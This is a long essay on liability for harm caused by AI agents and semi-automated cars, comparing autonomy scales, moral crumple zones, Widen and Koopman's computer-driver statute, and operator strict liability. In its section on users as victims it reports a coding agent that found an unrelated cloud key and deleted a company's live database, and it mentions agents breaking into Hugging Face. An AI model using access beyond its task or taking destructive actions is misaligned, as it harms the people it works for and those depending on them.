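The brief's table of levels was inspired by one in *AI Agents Are Here. What Now?* (2025), by Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In that table, the least agentic system produces text that has no effect on what the program does next. At successive levels above that, the model chooses between paths, chooses which tool to run and with what inputs, and decides whether to continue. At the highest level, it writes and runs new code. The table describes quite precisely how control passes from the developer to the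 software, but it covers much less about what a user can do, which is what a court would need to know about the clerk.

Interface suggests that an effective regime will often hold everyone on the development side jointly responsible, so that an injured person doesn't have to find out which company caused the error. It also uses the scale to identify where strict liability might be appropriate. It describes agents at Levels 1 to 3 as unlikely to be dangerous enough to justify it. Level 4 agents might be, depending on built-in checks such as approval of plans or sign-off for transactions, and Level 5 agents may well be.

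The brief asks for several practical measures:

- Developers would keep logs of an agent's decisions and of the moments when control passes between agent and human.
- Agents would carry identifiers, so that people know when they are dealing with one.
- Specialized insurance would pay victims promptly, and the insurer would then claim the money back from the responsible party.
- Policymakers would set duties of care for each level of autonomy. For users these would cover matters such as how they configure the agent, and for developers they would include safeguards against misuse.

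Interface's brief leaves open whether Level 5 agents should need official authorisation for some uses. Interface itself calls the lack of any authorisation scheme for agents a crucial difference from British cars. Nobody official has checked the agent, so its user has to take more care in choosing it. The brief therefore keeps some liability on users of even the most autonomous agents, because they might otherwise deploy them recklessly. This is sensible, but it means that liability no longer simply follows control, since a user who has no control over a running agent may still be liable for having decided to run it.

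The payment agent shows how hard the levels can be to apply. Its narrow task and its access to only the company's bank and accounts suggest a low level, but it decides by itself when to pay, which suggests a high one. In *Separating Capability from Permission*, Zheng, Dong and colleagues (2026) list the brief among several approaches to autonomy and object that such approaches often confuse what an agent can do with what its owner allows it to do, or look at only one dimension. The first objection seems right here, because a very capable agent that has to ask before each payment leaves the clerk with more control than a crude one that doesn't ask.

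### Scales based on the user's role

Two months after the brief, *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) proposed a scale that avoids this problem. It treats autonomy as a design decision, separate from capability, and defines each level by the role left to the user.

| Level | User's role | Who does the work | What the user can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | The user plans and decides; the agent helps on request | Start the agent or approve its actions |
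| 2 | Collaborator | Both plan and carry out tasks | Take over the agent's work at any point |
| 3 | Consultant | The agent does most of it and asks for expertise and preferences | Give feedback and request changes |
| 4 | Approver | The agent works alone until it gets stuck or reaches a consequential step | Approve or refuse, and set conditions for when it must ask |
| 5 | Observer | The agent does everything | Read the logs and use an emergency off switch |

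They illustrate the levels with one request, for a report on the economic impact of generative AI, and keep the model and tools the same throughout. As a collaborator, the user edits the agent's plan and keeps the data analysis for themselves. As an approver, the user supplies a password when the agent meets a login screen and confirms the report's format. As an observer, the user only receives the finished report.

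Feng and colleagues don't assign legal liability at any level. They propose "autonomy certificates". An outside body would test an agent and certify the highest level at which it operates, and a developer who gave the agent a new tool might have to renew the certificate. The agent would then have something like the official category that a car gets from type approval. But the approval of a Level 3 car rests on the system's ability to drive without supervision, and a certificate that an agent stays at or below Level 3 wouldn't show that anybody could safely stop watching it.

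The scale also reveals a problem with the first view. A clerk who can only watch payments and switch the whole agent off is an observer, the user's role at the highest level of autonomy. On Interface's reasoning, a user with so little control should bear less of the liability. Under the European line, a person who watches and can stop the system is a supervisor and keeps the responsibility. The DCAS driver can take over at any moment, as a collaborator can, but spends much of a motorway journey watching, as an observer does. A clerk who can cancel or correct individual payments is in a similar position. So it matters whether liability is based on what supervisors can do or on how they spend their time. The first view has to base it on what they can do, so it depends on people being able to intervene after a long spell of watching.

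*TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026), a method for rating the risk of agents that companies build for themselves, adopts the scale and calls for stricter controls at higher levels. In *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, Staufer, Feng and colleagues (2026) applied it to 30 prominent products, using public information up to the end of 2025. Most of the products covered a range of levels. The researchers placed ChatGPT Agent between Levels 2 and 4, and browser agents generally at Levels 4 and 5. On some business platforms, the user configures an agent in detail, and the agent then runs in response to an incoming email with no human involved. The law would therefore have to assign liability by the mode in use when the mistake happened, because assigning it by product would often give the wrong answer.

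Zheng and colleagues, most of whom work at an ExxonMobil technology company, come closer to saying who is responsible. Their scale of permitted autonomy runs from "hands on" through "instructions on", "eyes on" and "mind on" to "mind off". When an agent only gives advice, they hold the human who decides accountable. At "mind off", where the agent acts within policies that humans set beforehand, they hold the organisation that delegated the authority accountable. These are rules for running a company, and they don't cover whom a court should order to compensate an outsider.

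"Eyes on", the level closest to the clerk's, covers both agents whose actions need approval and agents whose actions somebody can undo. ExxonMobil put an agent that repairs gaps in drilling data at this level, although it was technically capable of more, because a bad repair can corrupt other data. A human monitors the results, approves consequential repairs and can reverse them. Car drivers can't undo their mistakes this way. If a company can recall a mistaken payment the next morning, it matters less whether the clerk reacted in time. But this level groups assisted agents with monitored ones, and the dispute is about whether their supervisors should be treated alike.

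### Who pays in the middle

Under European vehicle rules, the driver at any given moment either has to supervise or doesn't. The agent scales are gradual, and the company that lost €40,000 can't work out from a phrase like "responsibility begins to move" whether the provider owes it €4,000, €36,000 or nothing. Interface also gives two answers for Level 3. In its summary, responsibility starts moving to developers at that level, but in a later passage liability stays with users at Levels 1 to 3 and moves away from them only at Levels 4 and 5.

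The British Acts support a sliding scale less well than the brief suggests when it describes both as using levels of autonomy to allocate liability. Whether the government has approved a vehicle as self-driving and whether it was driving itself at the time are both yes-or-no questions. The closest thing to a gradual transfer is the transition period after a takeover request, but that is a deadline for the user to resume control, and responsibility doesn't shift to the user by degrees as it runs.

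The level numbers could cause confusion even if lawmakers agreed on the principle. *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a survey that compares several scales, includes one where the AI is a "collaborator" at Level 3. On the role-based scale, the user is a collaborator at Level 2. A contract that made the provider liable "from Level 3" would have to specify which scale applied.

Defenders of the gradual scales can reply that courts divide responsibility all the time. If the company sues the provider, a German court can reduce the award because the clerk ignored an obvious warning, just as it can when a pedestrian steps carelessly into the road. Nobody needs to know the percentages beforehand, and motor insurers sell policies without knowing them. On this reading, the levels help a court decide how much care to expect from each side, and the court works out the shares from the facts. Interface mostly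 presents its scale this way, as a source of "rules of thumb". *Position*, a companion paper by several of the same researchers (Pan, Swaroop and colleagues), proposes using technical research to help courts identify which harms from agents are foreseeable.

This is a good reply, but it gives up part of the first view's appeal. Motor insurers can price shared fault because they have seen huge numbers of similar crashes. They have no comparable record for payment agents, whose settings and abilities may change every few months. If the court will examine what the clerk could see and do anyway, the level adds little. The logs would matter more, and they are often poor. Staufer and colleagues found detailed records of an agent's actions and reasoning in only 10 of the 30 products. Twelve offered no usage monitoring, or only a notice when the user reached a limit.

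The company also needs a legal claim against the provider before a court can divide fault. The EU's new product liability rules don't cover purely financial loss, so the company would probably have to rely on its contract with the provider or prove that the provider was careless. Suppose, too, that the clerk was watching properly and the changed account number appeared only two seconds before the money left. A court couldn't assign the clerk a share of the fault, because the clerk did nothing wrong. The company would still bear the whole €40,000 unless it could make the provider pay.

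## Second view: the maker answers once the human only watches

Under the second view, the provider would owe the company its €40,000 even though a clerk was watching, because the changed account number appeared only two seconds before the money left. Supporters of this view agree that responsibility should follow control, but they don't count a stop button as control if a person who has watched the agent work correctly all morning can't press it in time. A clerk who approves each payment would still answer for careless approvals, but the provider would answer once the clerk only watches, as the manufacturer would for most DCAS crashes.

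It is unfair to blame people for failing at something that people in general can't do, and fault liability already spares a clerk who wasn't careless. But that doesn't mean the provider should pay. The company chose the agent and saved money by using it, so perhaps the company should bear the loss. Supporters of the second view need a further argument for holding the provider liable, and their best one is about who can prevent the error most cheaply.

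### The moral crumple zone

In *Moral Crumple Zones*, the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish (2019) argues that people who operate automated systems can end up protecting the technology's reputation, much as a car's crumple zone protects the people inside by absorbing the force of a collision. When the system fails, the nearest human gets the blame despite having had only limited control over it, even if nobody intended this. For example, US prosecutors charged the person behind the wheel after fatal crashes involving an Uber test car and a Tesla on Autopilot.

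Elish's aviation example is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 on its way from Rio de Janeiro to Paris, killing all 228 people on board. The plane was an Airbus A330, whose computers normally override any command that would cause a stall (when the wings meet the air at too steep an angle and lose lift). During the flight, ice crystals blocked the tubes that measure airspeed. The autopilot couldn't work without a speed reading, so the aircraft switched to a mode that put the pilots in control and removed the protection against stalling.

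The two junior pilots had spent most of their flying hours in aircraft that pilots mainly monitor. One of them pulled the stick back, which raised the nose, and a recorded voice announced a stall. The remedy was to lower the nose, but the pilot kept trying to climb. At one point, one pushed forward while the other pulled back, and the controls let neither feel what the other was doing. The wings should have met the air at an angle of about 3 degrees. When the angle reached 41 degrees, the computer treated the reading as invalid and stopped announcing the stall. After that, whenever a pilot correctly lowered the nose, the reading became valid again and the stall warning came back. The aircraft hit the water four minutes and twenty seconds after the tubes froze.

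French investigators found a combination of causes, including the frozen tubes, the system's feedback, and the crew's training and responses, but American news reports focused on the pilots. Airbus already knew that the tubes could ice up and had begun replacing them, but this aircraft still had the old ones. Elish traces part of the problem to certification. Under the American standards, an autopilot is working correctly as long as it gives the pilot a specified time to take over. If the handover goes wrong, the autopilot has still met its specification, so the failure is counted as the pilot's.

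The approval of DCAS has a similar weakness, because UN Regulation 171 rests on the assumption that the driver's involvement makes up for what the software can't do. Still, Flight 447 is weaker support for the second view than its fame suggests. The pilots had minutes to respond rather than half a second, and by Elish's own account they had enough information to recover. Elish also writes about public blame, not legal liability. Public blame can influence courts, though, and there is some evidence that it falls more heavily on the human. When researchers asked almost 5,000 people about accidents in which a driver and a semi-automated car both made mistakes, they blamed the driver more, according to the Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *Semi-Autonomous Cars*.

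Elish's counterexample is the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine. In the mid-1980s, a software error caused it to give patients massive overdoses while its display indicated that it had not delivered the dose. Patients sued the manufacturer, and the technicians largely escaped blame because they couldn't have known. A clerk is therefore most likely to be blamed when the warning sign was technically on the screen. This gives providers an incentive to show the clerk forty details of every payment, which makes the clerk easier to blame and probably makes the one wrong detail harder to find.

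In *Unsafe at any AUC*, Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026) see a similar shift in AI safety work, where some methods push the job of noticing danger onto operators and users. But they also draw on a long tradition of accident research, which finds that disasters usually have several causes and can happen even when every component works as specified. That makes it hard to blame any single party, whether the maker or the clerk.

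Writing for the European Transport Safety Council, Mütze (2024) argues in *Risks of hands-off driving and system-initiated lane changes* that "supervisor" would be a better word than "driver" for someone using DCAS, because the system does most of the controlling. Driving lessons don't train people to supervise software, and people are bad at it over long periods. Mütze also asks why regulators still hold the driver responsible when Level 3 systems are already on sale.

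The DCAS rules that permit overtaking without confirmation also let drivers take their hands off the wheel on motorways, and ETSC objected that the human would remain "100% legally responsible". ETSC wants regulators to prohibit such functions in DCAS until scientists agree that they are safe, and to put the effort into automated driving instead. The second view would leave these systems on sale but change who answers for them.

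### When the computer counts as the driver

William Widen, a law professor at the University of Miami, and Philip Koopman, a vehicle-safety engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, have turned the complaint into rules that American states could adopt. Their paper *The Awkward Middle for Automated Vehicles* (2023) covers cars in which a human and a computer share the driving. They worry that these arrangements are so complicated that the human's supposed carelessness becomes an "overbroad liability shield" for manufacturers, and they want a statute to specify when that carelessness counts.

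Widen and Koopman (2024), in *Liability Rules for Automated Vehicle*, propose a model statute based on a legal fiction, the "computer driver". A computer driver is negligent if it drives less carefully than an attentive, unimpaired human would have driven in similar circumstances. Because software has no money, the manufacturer is liable for its negligence, as Koopman (2023) recommended to the US Congress in *Written Testimony of Dr. Philip Koopman*. A cyclist hit by a car that ran a red light would only have to prove that the car ran the light. The cyclist would not have to find the mistake in the code, which can cost more than all but the largest claims are worth.

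Widen and Koopman sort driving into four modes, which they explain informally in the Center for Auto Safety podcast *Part 2 with Philip Koopman and William H. Widen*.

| Mode | Who is driving | Who answers for the driving |
|---|---|---|
| Conventional | A human, perhaps with momentary help from the car | The human driver |
| Supervisory | A computer steers on a sustained basis, and a human has some part in keeping the car safe | The manufacturer, until responsibility returns to the human |
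| Autonomous | A computer, with no human attention needed | The manufacturer |
| Testing | An unfinished system, with a qualified test driver on board | The manufacturer |

The supervisory mode covers both Level 2 and Level 3, so Europe's line between assisted and automated driving disappears inside it. Koopman considers that line arbitrary from a consumer's point of view. What matters in this scheme is whether the computer is steering and whether it has properly handed the job back. Koopman stated the rules in AutoVision News' *The Moral Crumple Zone*:

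- While the computer driver is steering, it has the duty of care, and the manufacturer answers for any breach.
- The duty can return to the human in two ways. Either the computer asks the human to take over, or the human ignores warnings from the system that monitors the driver's attention.
- In both cases the human has a "safe harbor" of ten seconds to regain control before the duty passes back.

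Under the model statute, the human can't be at fault "as a matter of law" during part of the takeover period, so a jury couldn't decide otherwise. Koopman (2023), in *A Liability (Duty of Care) Approach for Automated Vehicles in Three Parts*, mentions two further rules for the supervisory mode. The car must have effective driver monitoring, and the human must intervene when they could reasonably be expected to know to do so. A driver who sees a cyclist ahead, has plenty of time to brake and does nothing is presumably at fault under the second rule, even if no alarm has sounded.

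Widen and Koopman take the ten seconds from UN Regulation 157, which sets a rule for the car, and apply them to the person instead. Their reason for having a grace period is hard to dispute, since without one a car could drive towards a cliff, hand over control a tenth of a second before the edge and leave the human with the blame. But ten seconds may not be enough, and in *Level 3 Automated Vehicles and Criminal Law* (Jurist, 2023) they ask what should happen when the car has already put the driver in a position from which nobody could recover. The period can also be too long. At 130 km/h a car covers about 360 metres in ten seconds, and a driver who was alert throughout may not deserve immunity for the whole period. The statute would need to specify whether the duty to intervene still applies during the grace period.

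These rules would change more for an injured American than for an injured German, who can already claim from the keeper's insurer. In Germany, they would mainly affect what the insurer could recover from the manufacturer after paying that claim. The insurer would have to show that the system drove badly, but not that it was defective, and the driver's inattention would reduce the amount only if responsibility had returned to the driver. The Bundestag would also have to drop the presumption that the driver was at fault, at least while DCAS was steering.

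On this view, the payment agent's provider would answer for payments the agent chose. The clerk would answer if they ignored an alert, or recognised a fraud and let the payment through. The grace period could last an afternoon, longer than in a car, because the agent can usually hold a payment while it waits for a reply.

### Who can prevent the error most cheaply

Lawyers and economists commonly argue that liability should fall on whoever can prevent the harm at the lowest cost. That party will take a precaution if it costs less than the compensation it would otherwise owe. Placing liability on anyone else mostly transfers money without preventing harm. In the Center for Auto Safety's *Part 1 with Philip Koopman and William H. Widen*, Widen applies this reasoning to self-driving cars. He argues that the company that developed the software can affect how well it drives, but an owner who has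 pressed the start button cannot.

For a monitored agent, the answer depends on how many errors the watcher catches. In an invented example, a company's agent makes 100,000 payments a year and gets one in 1,000 wrong, at an average loss of €2,000, so the errors cost €200,000 a year if nobody prevents any. Paying a clerk to watch the agent costs €60,000 a year. The provider can instead build a check on account numbers that prevents 90% of the errors. The check costs €800,000 a year, or €80,000 for each of the ten similar customers it serves.

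With the check and no clerk, the yearly cost per customer is €80,000 plus €20,000 for the remaining errors, or €100,000. With the clerk and no check, it is €60,000 plus the cost of the errors the clerk misses. That comes to €80,000 if the clerk catches 90% of the errors and €160,000 if the clerk catches half. The clerk is less expensive than the check only if they catch more than 80%. Below 30%, the clerk costs more than the errors they prevent, so the company would spend less with neither the clerk nor the check than with the clerk alone.

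In general, let *L* be the yearly loss with no precautions, *W* the cost of watching, *F* the customer's share of the cost of the fix, and *s* the share of errors that the fix prevents. The watcher is the cheaper preventer only if the share of errors they catch is greater than *s* − (*F* − *W*)/*L*. The number of customers matters a great deal, because the provider pays for the check once while every customer has to pay for its own clerk:

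| Customers sharing the check | Cost of the check per customer | Total with remaining errors | The clerk is cheaper if they catch more than |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | €160,000 | €180,000 | 40% |
| 10 | €80,000 | €100,000 | 80% |
| 40 | €20,000 | €40,000 | Impossible, since the clerk alone costs €60,000 |

So the argument favours holding the provider responsible for a widely sold agent, and the watcher responsible for an agent built for a handful of customers, provided the watcher catches enough errors. The threshold also depends on the cost of watching. If the clerk can watch while doing other work, and spends only €10,000 worth of time on it, the threshold for ten customers falls from 80% to 55%. But a clerk who is doing other work will probably catch fewer errors.

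The catch rate also depends partly on the provider. If the provider highlights changed account numbers and delays the first payment to any new account, a clerk who caught 30% of errors may catch 85%. A low catch rate can therefore be a reason to examine the provider's design before the clerk's performance.

*Redefining the Standard of Human Oversight for AI Negligence*, Htin's commentary in the Harvard Journal of Law & Technology's online Digest, builds a legal standard on similar reasoning. Htin objects that laws require a human to oversee AI without ensuring that the human can. The commentary uses the Learned Hand formula, named after an American judge, under which somebody is negligent if they fail to take a precaution whose burden is less than the probability of harm multiplied by the size of the loss. In an invented example, an ordinary payment carries an expected loss of €2, so a clerk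 who costs €30 an hour needn't spend more than four minutes checking it. But if a hospital buys an AI system because it detects tumours that doctors can't see, a doctor can't verify the result however long they spend on it, and the formula no longer gives a sensible answer.

Htin would therefore define care through duties on the companies involved. Deployers would have to design the human's role around what people can do. For instance, they might require judges to write down their reasoning before seeing the software's risk score, or train staff to recognise the system's failures. Developers would have to show that their systems were robust. After an unexplained harm, a court would presume the developer was negligent unless it had followed a recognised risk-management standard. Deployers and developers would both have to monitor the system in use and report failures.

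This standard would stop courts from treating the mere presence of a human as a safeguard, but it supports only part of the second view. A developer with its paperwork in order could rebut the presumption, and the victim of an unexplained error might then get nothing from that developer. Htin accepts this because strict liability for every unforeseen harm could discourage innovation and open-source development. Because two companies would have duties, a court may also have to work out which of them failed. For automated driving, Bertolini and Riccaboni (2020), in *Grounding the case for a European approach*, prefer to name one responsible party in advance, so that nobody has to sort this out after a crash. That would be quicker for the victim, but it would sometimes make a company liable when it did nothing wrong.

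### Attention, misuse and unforeseen uses

Supervisors may stop paying attention if somebody else is liable for their mistakes. This risk is modest for drivers, because they are sitting in the car that would crash. Under Widen and Koopman's rules, they also become responsible again if they ignore the car's warnings. Koopman adds in *Level 2 Automated Vehicle Safety* that blaming drivers does little to make them attentive. After a car has stopped correctly at 999 stop signs, few people will be ready to brake at the thousandth, whatever the manual says. When somebody attributes a crash to inattention, Koopman would ask whether the monitoring system detected the inattention, and whether the car then slowed down or otherwise reduced the risk.

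A clerk isn't in physical danger, so the worry is more serious for agents. In the invented example, if the threat of liability raises the clerk's catch rate from 30% to 35%, the company saves €10,000 a year, whereas replacing the clerk with the provider's check saves €100,000. If the threat raised the rate from 30% to 90%, it would save €120,000 and the objection would succeed. But that would mean people could do the watching when they tried, so the second view's main premise would be false for that job.

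Misuse is easier to deal with. Some drivers have attached devices to the steering wheel to imitate a hand, or held a phone above it so that the camera registers them as watching the road. A sensible version of the second view leaves these drivers partly at fault. Widen and Koopman suggest that the manufacturer should pay the victim first and could then pursue an owner who had tampered with the car. A rule about compensation doesn't have to excuse crimes such as drink-driving, so those offences can stay as they are.

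Misuse by the human doesn't clear the maker either. NTSB (2026), the US National Transportation Safety Board, investigated two crashes of Fords using the company's hands-free assistance system. In both, neither the driver nor the system braked or steered just before impact. The investigators listed alcohol-impaired driving and the limitations of driver monitoring among the safety issues. A court could hold a drunk driver and the manufacturer of a poor monitoring system jointly responsible and divide the damages between them. A clerk could defeat monitoring much as a driver does with an imitation hand, by running a script that clicks "continue" whenever the agent checks that someone is there. Glancing away for a few seconds is an ordinary lapse, and courts that treated it as misuse too would be returning to the first view.

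The remaining objection is that makers can't foresee every use. For cars, Koopman has a fairly convincing reply. A manufacturer can program the car not to engage on the wrong kind of road, or to warn the driver and hand over in an orderly way in fog. Drivers can't be expected to judge how faded a lane marking has to be before the camera stops detecting it. Koopman also distinguishes a clear limitation, such as not handling traffic lights at all, from a defect, such as a sudden swerve that no ordinary person could correct. Telling supervisors that the system "might not detect all traffic lights" doesn't help them, because they still don't know which ones to watch for, and a notice that an agent can make mistakes has the same problem.

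The reply is weaker for a general-purpose agent. Its provider may not know whether a customer will use it to book meeting rooms or to move money, and can't easily build a check on supplier accounts it has never seen. The company that connects the agent to its bank can limit it to known accounts in a few minutes, at almost no cost. In that case the company can prevent the harm at the lowest cost, so the economic argument for the second view becomes a reason not to hold the provider responsible.

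## Third view: whoever puts the system to use answers, whatever the mode

A company that uses a general-purpose agent decides what the agent is for and which systems it can access. On the third view, that company should therefore pay when the agent harms an outsider, whether or not anyone was supervising it.

Suppose a property company uses an AI agent to have abandoned garages cleared. The agent confuses two garage numbers, and a removal crew takes a neighbour's furniture, worth €12,000, to the dump. The property company pays the neighbour whether a clerk approved the booking, watched it go through on a screen, or was asleep at home, so the neighbour doesn't need to find out which. The company can then try to recover the money from the agent's provider.

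The main argument for this view is that the neighbour would struggle to prove a case under the other two. The records that would show what the clerk could see and do belong to the companies the neighbour might sue. Under the first view, the neighbour may have to show that the clerk was careless, and under the second, that the clerk was only watching. Many people with a €12,000 loss would give up before a court decided either question. The property company and the provider have a contract and can argue about control once the neighbour has the money.

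The company also saves wages by using the agent, and it can spread the cost of occasional mistakes over its prices, while the neighbour can't. The German rule that a car's keeper pays whether a human or a computer was driving rests on much the same reasoning.

A rule that ignores the mode is also harder to game. Under the second view, the company answers for bookings its clerk approves and the provider answers for bookings the clerk only watches, so the company could shift its liability to the provider by changing one setting.

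### Treating the agent like an employee

The simplest legal model already makes employers pay for their employees' mistakes at work. In *AI and Liability*, the security expert Bruce Schneier (2026) applies it to software, writing that "AI agents are agents of the person or organization that deploys them" and that the law should treat them that way. A company would be liable for inaccuracies in summaries written by people it hired, and bound by a contract that a human representative signed in its name. If companies could escape liability by using software, they would have a reason to replace people with it even where it did the job worse, because it would be cheaper and they wouldn't have to pay for its mistakes. Courts have already refused to let Air Canada and Google disown what their AI systems told the public.

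This is a strong argument against letting the deployer off. It doesn't settle whether the deployer or the provider should bear the final cost.

A court would also have to adapt the comparison before using it. An employer normally pays because an employee did something wrong, and software can't be careless in the ordinary sense. A court could instead ask whether a competent employee would have made the same mistake, which is close to the test Widen and Koopman propose for their "computer driver". Software that confuses two garage numbers fails that test. But if the landlord's register listed the wrong number, a careful employee would have sent the crew to the same garage, and the neighbour might get nothing from the property company.

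Countries also differ in how strict they are with employers. In English and American law, an employer can't escape liability by showing that it chose and supervised the employee well. In Germany it can, at least towards people it has no contract with, because section 831 of the civil code only presumes that the employer was at fault. A German company might then defend itself by proving that its clerk had watched the agent attentively, and the neighbour would again have to argue about supervision.

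The employee model can also make the provider liable. PYMNTS's *Who Is Legally Responsible When an AI Agent Causes Harm?* (2026) summarises an analysis by the law firm Frankfurt Kurnit Klein & Selz, which discusses a discrimination case against Workday, a seller of personnel software. A US court let the claims proceed on the theory that Workday's screening tool had acted as an agent of the employers using it, so Workday might be liable. PYMNTS also describes a California law, in force since January 2026, that bars companies that build, alter or use AI from blaming the software in their defence, but the law doesn't settle which of them has to pay the neighbour.

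Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), also rejects the idea that agents act for themselves. At a Reuters event on 25 September 2026, he compared them to tools and said that when a tool does what somebody told it to do, nobody asks "what do we do about the tool?" Zweifel-Keegan, in *The FTC says your company's agents are your problem*, quotes this remark and his view that "audit trails tell the real story". According to Hennis (2026), in *Why AI Agent Liability Follows The Instruction*, Ferguson added that some companies had described their systems as beyond human control, but that later reviews of the records showed the systems carrying out instructions.

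Ferguson announced no rule. Reuters took the remarks to be about developers, while Hennis, who writes for a training company, applies them to whoever gave the instruction, which is often the business using the agent. The difference didn't matter when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, the incident that Zweifel-Keegan says changed the debate in Washington, because OpenAI had both built the agents and set them to work. It matters for the garage, where the provider built the agent and the property company told it to book a clearance, but nobody told it to book the wrong one. Holding whoever gave the instruction responsible works well when they asked for what caused the harm, but not when the agent misunderstood the request.

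The reasoning also doesn't carry over easily to criminal law. Zweifel-Keegan reports that Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown, testified in the Senate that American hacking laws fit agents poorly. The main statute requires a person to have accessed a computer intentionally. The third view is therefore best read as a rule about compensation only.

### Strict liability for the operator

A stricter rule would make the company pay even if no careful employee could have avoided the mistake. The European Parliament's *Civil liability regime for artificial intelligence* (2020) contains a complete draft of such a rule. In October 2020, Parliament voted by 626 to 25, with 40 abstentions, to ask the Commission to propose the draft as a regulation.

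The draft makes the "operator" liable, on the ground that an operator controls a risk much as a car owner does. There are two kinds of operator. A frontend operator, such as the property company, has some control over a risk connected with the system's operation and benefits from that operation. A backend operator continuously defines the technology's features and supplies data and essential support, which could describe the provider of an agent that runs in the cloud. The draft leaves out backend operators that product liability law already covers. The clerk is probably not an operator, because the company gets the benefit, and would be liable at most for gross negligence or deliberate harm.

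The rule is stricter for high-risk systems, which the Commission would list. Their operators would have to carry insurance and could escape liability only in cases of force majeure or if the victim was solely to blame. They would owe up to €2 million for death or injury and up to €1 million for property damage and certain financial losses. For all other systems, the draft presumes that the operator was at fault. To avoid liability, the operator would usually have to prove that it chose a suitable system, put it into operation properly, monitored it and installed the updates.

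An agent that books garage clearances would presumably belong with the other systems, for which the mode does matter. A company may be able to prove that it monitored the agent if a clerk was watching, but probably not if it let the agent run overnight. This is almost the reverse of the first view, on which the user's responsibility ends once the provider has declared that nobody needs to watch.

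The Commission never proposed this regulation. It proposed a narrower AI Liability Directive, which would have helped claimants with evidence, and later withdrew it, as Inside Privacy's *European Parliament Study Recommends Strict Liability Regime for High-Risk AI Systems* notes.

In *Artificial Intelligence and Civil Liability*, a study for the Parliament's legal affairs committee, Bertolini (2025) argues for going back to strict liability, but only for systems that count as high-risk under the AI Act. Bertolini calls for a single responsible operator in the abstract, but in the detailed chapters allows for that option and prefers to make the provider and the deployer each strictly liable for its own activities. The provider would pay if the injured person was using a product or service sold under the provider's name, and another business would pay if it was using the system in its work.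 Bertolini expects that a simple look at the facts would show which of them is liable.

Bertolini's main objection to the Parliament's draft is that it can make several operators liable together. In the study's example, a man with a bionic arm drives off the road and dies. He may have steered badly, the arm may have misread his nerve signals, or somebody may have serviced it poorly. Bertolini argues that joint liability doesn't help if each operator answers only for the risk it controlled, because the claimant still has to prove which risk caused the crash. If every operator is liable whatever the cause, they all have to insure against the same accident. The first point seems overstated, since Article 4 of the draft makes an operator liable for any harm the system causes, without limiting this to the risk it controlled, but the duplicated insurance is a real cost.

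| Proposal | Systems covered | Who pays the outsider | What excuses them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employer's liability, as in Schneier's comparison | All | The deployer | In some countries, careful selection and supervision |
| European Parliament, high-risk systems | Those on the Commission's list | The operators, jointly | Force majeure, or a victim solely to blame |
| European Parliament, other systems | All the rest | The operators, jointly | Proof of due care, force majeure, or a victim solely to blame |
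| Bertolini | High-risk under the AI Act | The provider or the deployer, depending on whose product or service it was | Force majeure, and perhaps a victim's recklessness |

### When the user is the victim

None of this is much help to the company whose payment agent sent €40,000 to a fraudster. That company was both the user and the victim, and the Parliament's draft doesn't let operators claim for their own losses. Germany's keeper liability likewise doesn't cover a driver injured at the wheel.

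With agents this may well be the more common kind of loss. Brinsa (2026), in *Rogue AI Is Becoming a Corporate Alibi*, describes an incident in April 2026 at PocketOS, a small company that makes software for car-rental businesses. A coding agent working in a test environment ran into a problem with its login credentials. In a file that had nothing to do with its task, the agent came across a key to PocketOS's cloud hosting. With that key it deleted the volume where the live database was stored. Operator liability might make PocketOS pay its customers, but would give it no claim of its own.

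Herbosch (2025), in *Liability for AI Agents*, addresses this case directly and reaches a conclusion that differs from the third view. Herbosch starts by observing that people who choose to use an agent also choose how far to rely on it. If they bear their own losses, they have a reason to check the results worth checking, and even a poor agent does little harm when its users are cautious. The developer would then only need to tell users what the agent does badly, and informed users would buy the better agents.

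But developers can't fully describe behaviour they can't predict, so Herbosch concludes that they should be strictly liable for the harm their agents cause, with two exceptions. One is harm that results from a deployer's informed and voluntary decision. The other is harm caused by agents that greatly benefit people other than their users, where Herbosch would spread the cost across society, for instance through compulsory insurance. Both assume that the victim wasn't careless.

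Deployers would still answer for their own carelessness, and the better informed they were, the more care they would owe. A doctor who relies on a simple classification tool after clear warnings is close to strictly liable for doing so. Someone riding in an autonomous car owes much less, because nobody can foresee all the ways it might fail. On this approach, PocketOS would have a good claim if it had no reason to expect the agent to search other files for keys, but a weak one if the provider had warned it of exactly that and it had left the key there anyway.

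This is a sensible way to divide a loss between two companies, but it works less well for the neighbour, who would have to find out how well the provider had informed the property company before knowing which of them to sue.

### Consumers and businesses

If a pensioner's personal agent had made the same garage booking, the pensioner would bear the €12,000 loss under a strict version of the third view. The pensioner can't test the agent or negotiate its terms, and has no customers over whom to spread the loss. Schneier similarly asks whether Visa will take responsibility if one of the personal shopping agents that Visa and OpenAI have announced buys something the customer didn't want. Under the rule that an agent belongs to whoever deploys it, it is unclear who is responsible, because the customer switched the agent on but the companies designed it and run it.

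The Parliament's draft gives consumers some protection. A private person can be an operator, but outside the high-risk category a court would expect less care from a consumer than from a professional. A consumer operating a high-risk system would be strictly liable and would need insurance, like any private car owner.

Bertolini's preferred version protects consumers completely, because the AI Act's definition of a deployer excludes personal, non-professional use. But it doesn't cover the neighbour, who wasn't using the provider's product and wasn't harmed by another business's use of it. The obvious fix is to make the provider compensate outsiders whenever the user is a consumer. Business use would then fall under the third view, and consumer use under something close to the second.

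That split also has awkward cases. A freelance bookkeeper may use the same agent as the pensioner, on the same subscription, with no better means of checking it. Still, before they start, people usually know whether they are using an agent for work, but often can't know whether a court will decide that they had control of it. A bookkeeper can also buy business insurance and include the premium in their fees, if insurers offer suitable cover.

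### Getting the money back from the provider

For businesses, whether it is fair to pay first depends on what they can recover afterwards. Under the Parliament's draft, an operator who has compensated the victim in full can claim from the other operators in proportion to how much control each had over the risk, or from the producer if the system was defective. The businesses will therefore still dispute who had control. The provider will argue that the clerk should have noticed the wrong garage number, and the property company will reply that the clerk had forty bookings on the screen. The first two views still differ on who should win that dispute, but the neighbour is paid before it is settled.

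The provider's standard terms may already limit what the property company can recover from it, perhaps to a year's subscription fees. As PYMNTS's summary notes, contracts between a vendor and a business don't bind consumers, so the limit would apply to the property company but not to the neighbour. The Parliament asked the Commission to consider rules against clauses that exclude liability, including in contracts between businesses. Without such rules, a large provider could leave most of the cost with its smaller customers.

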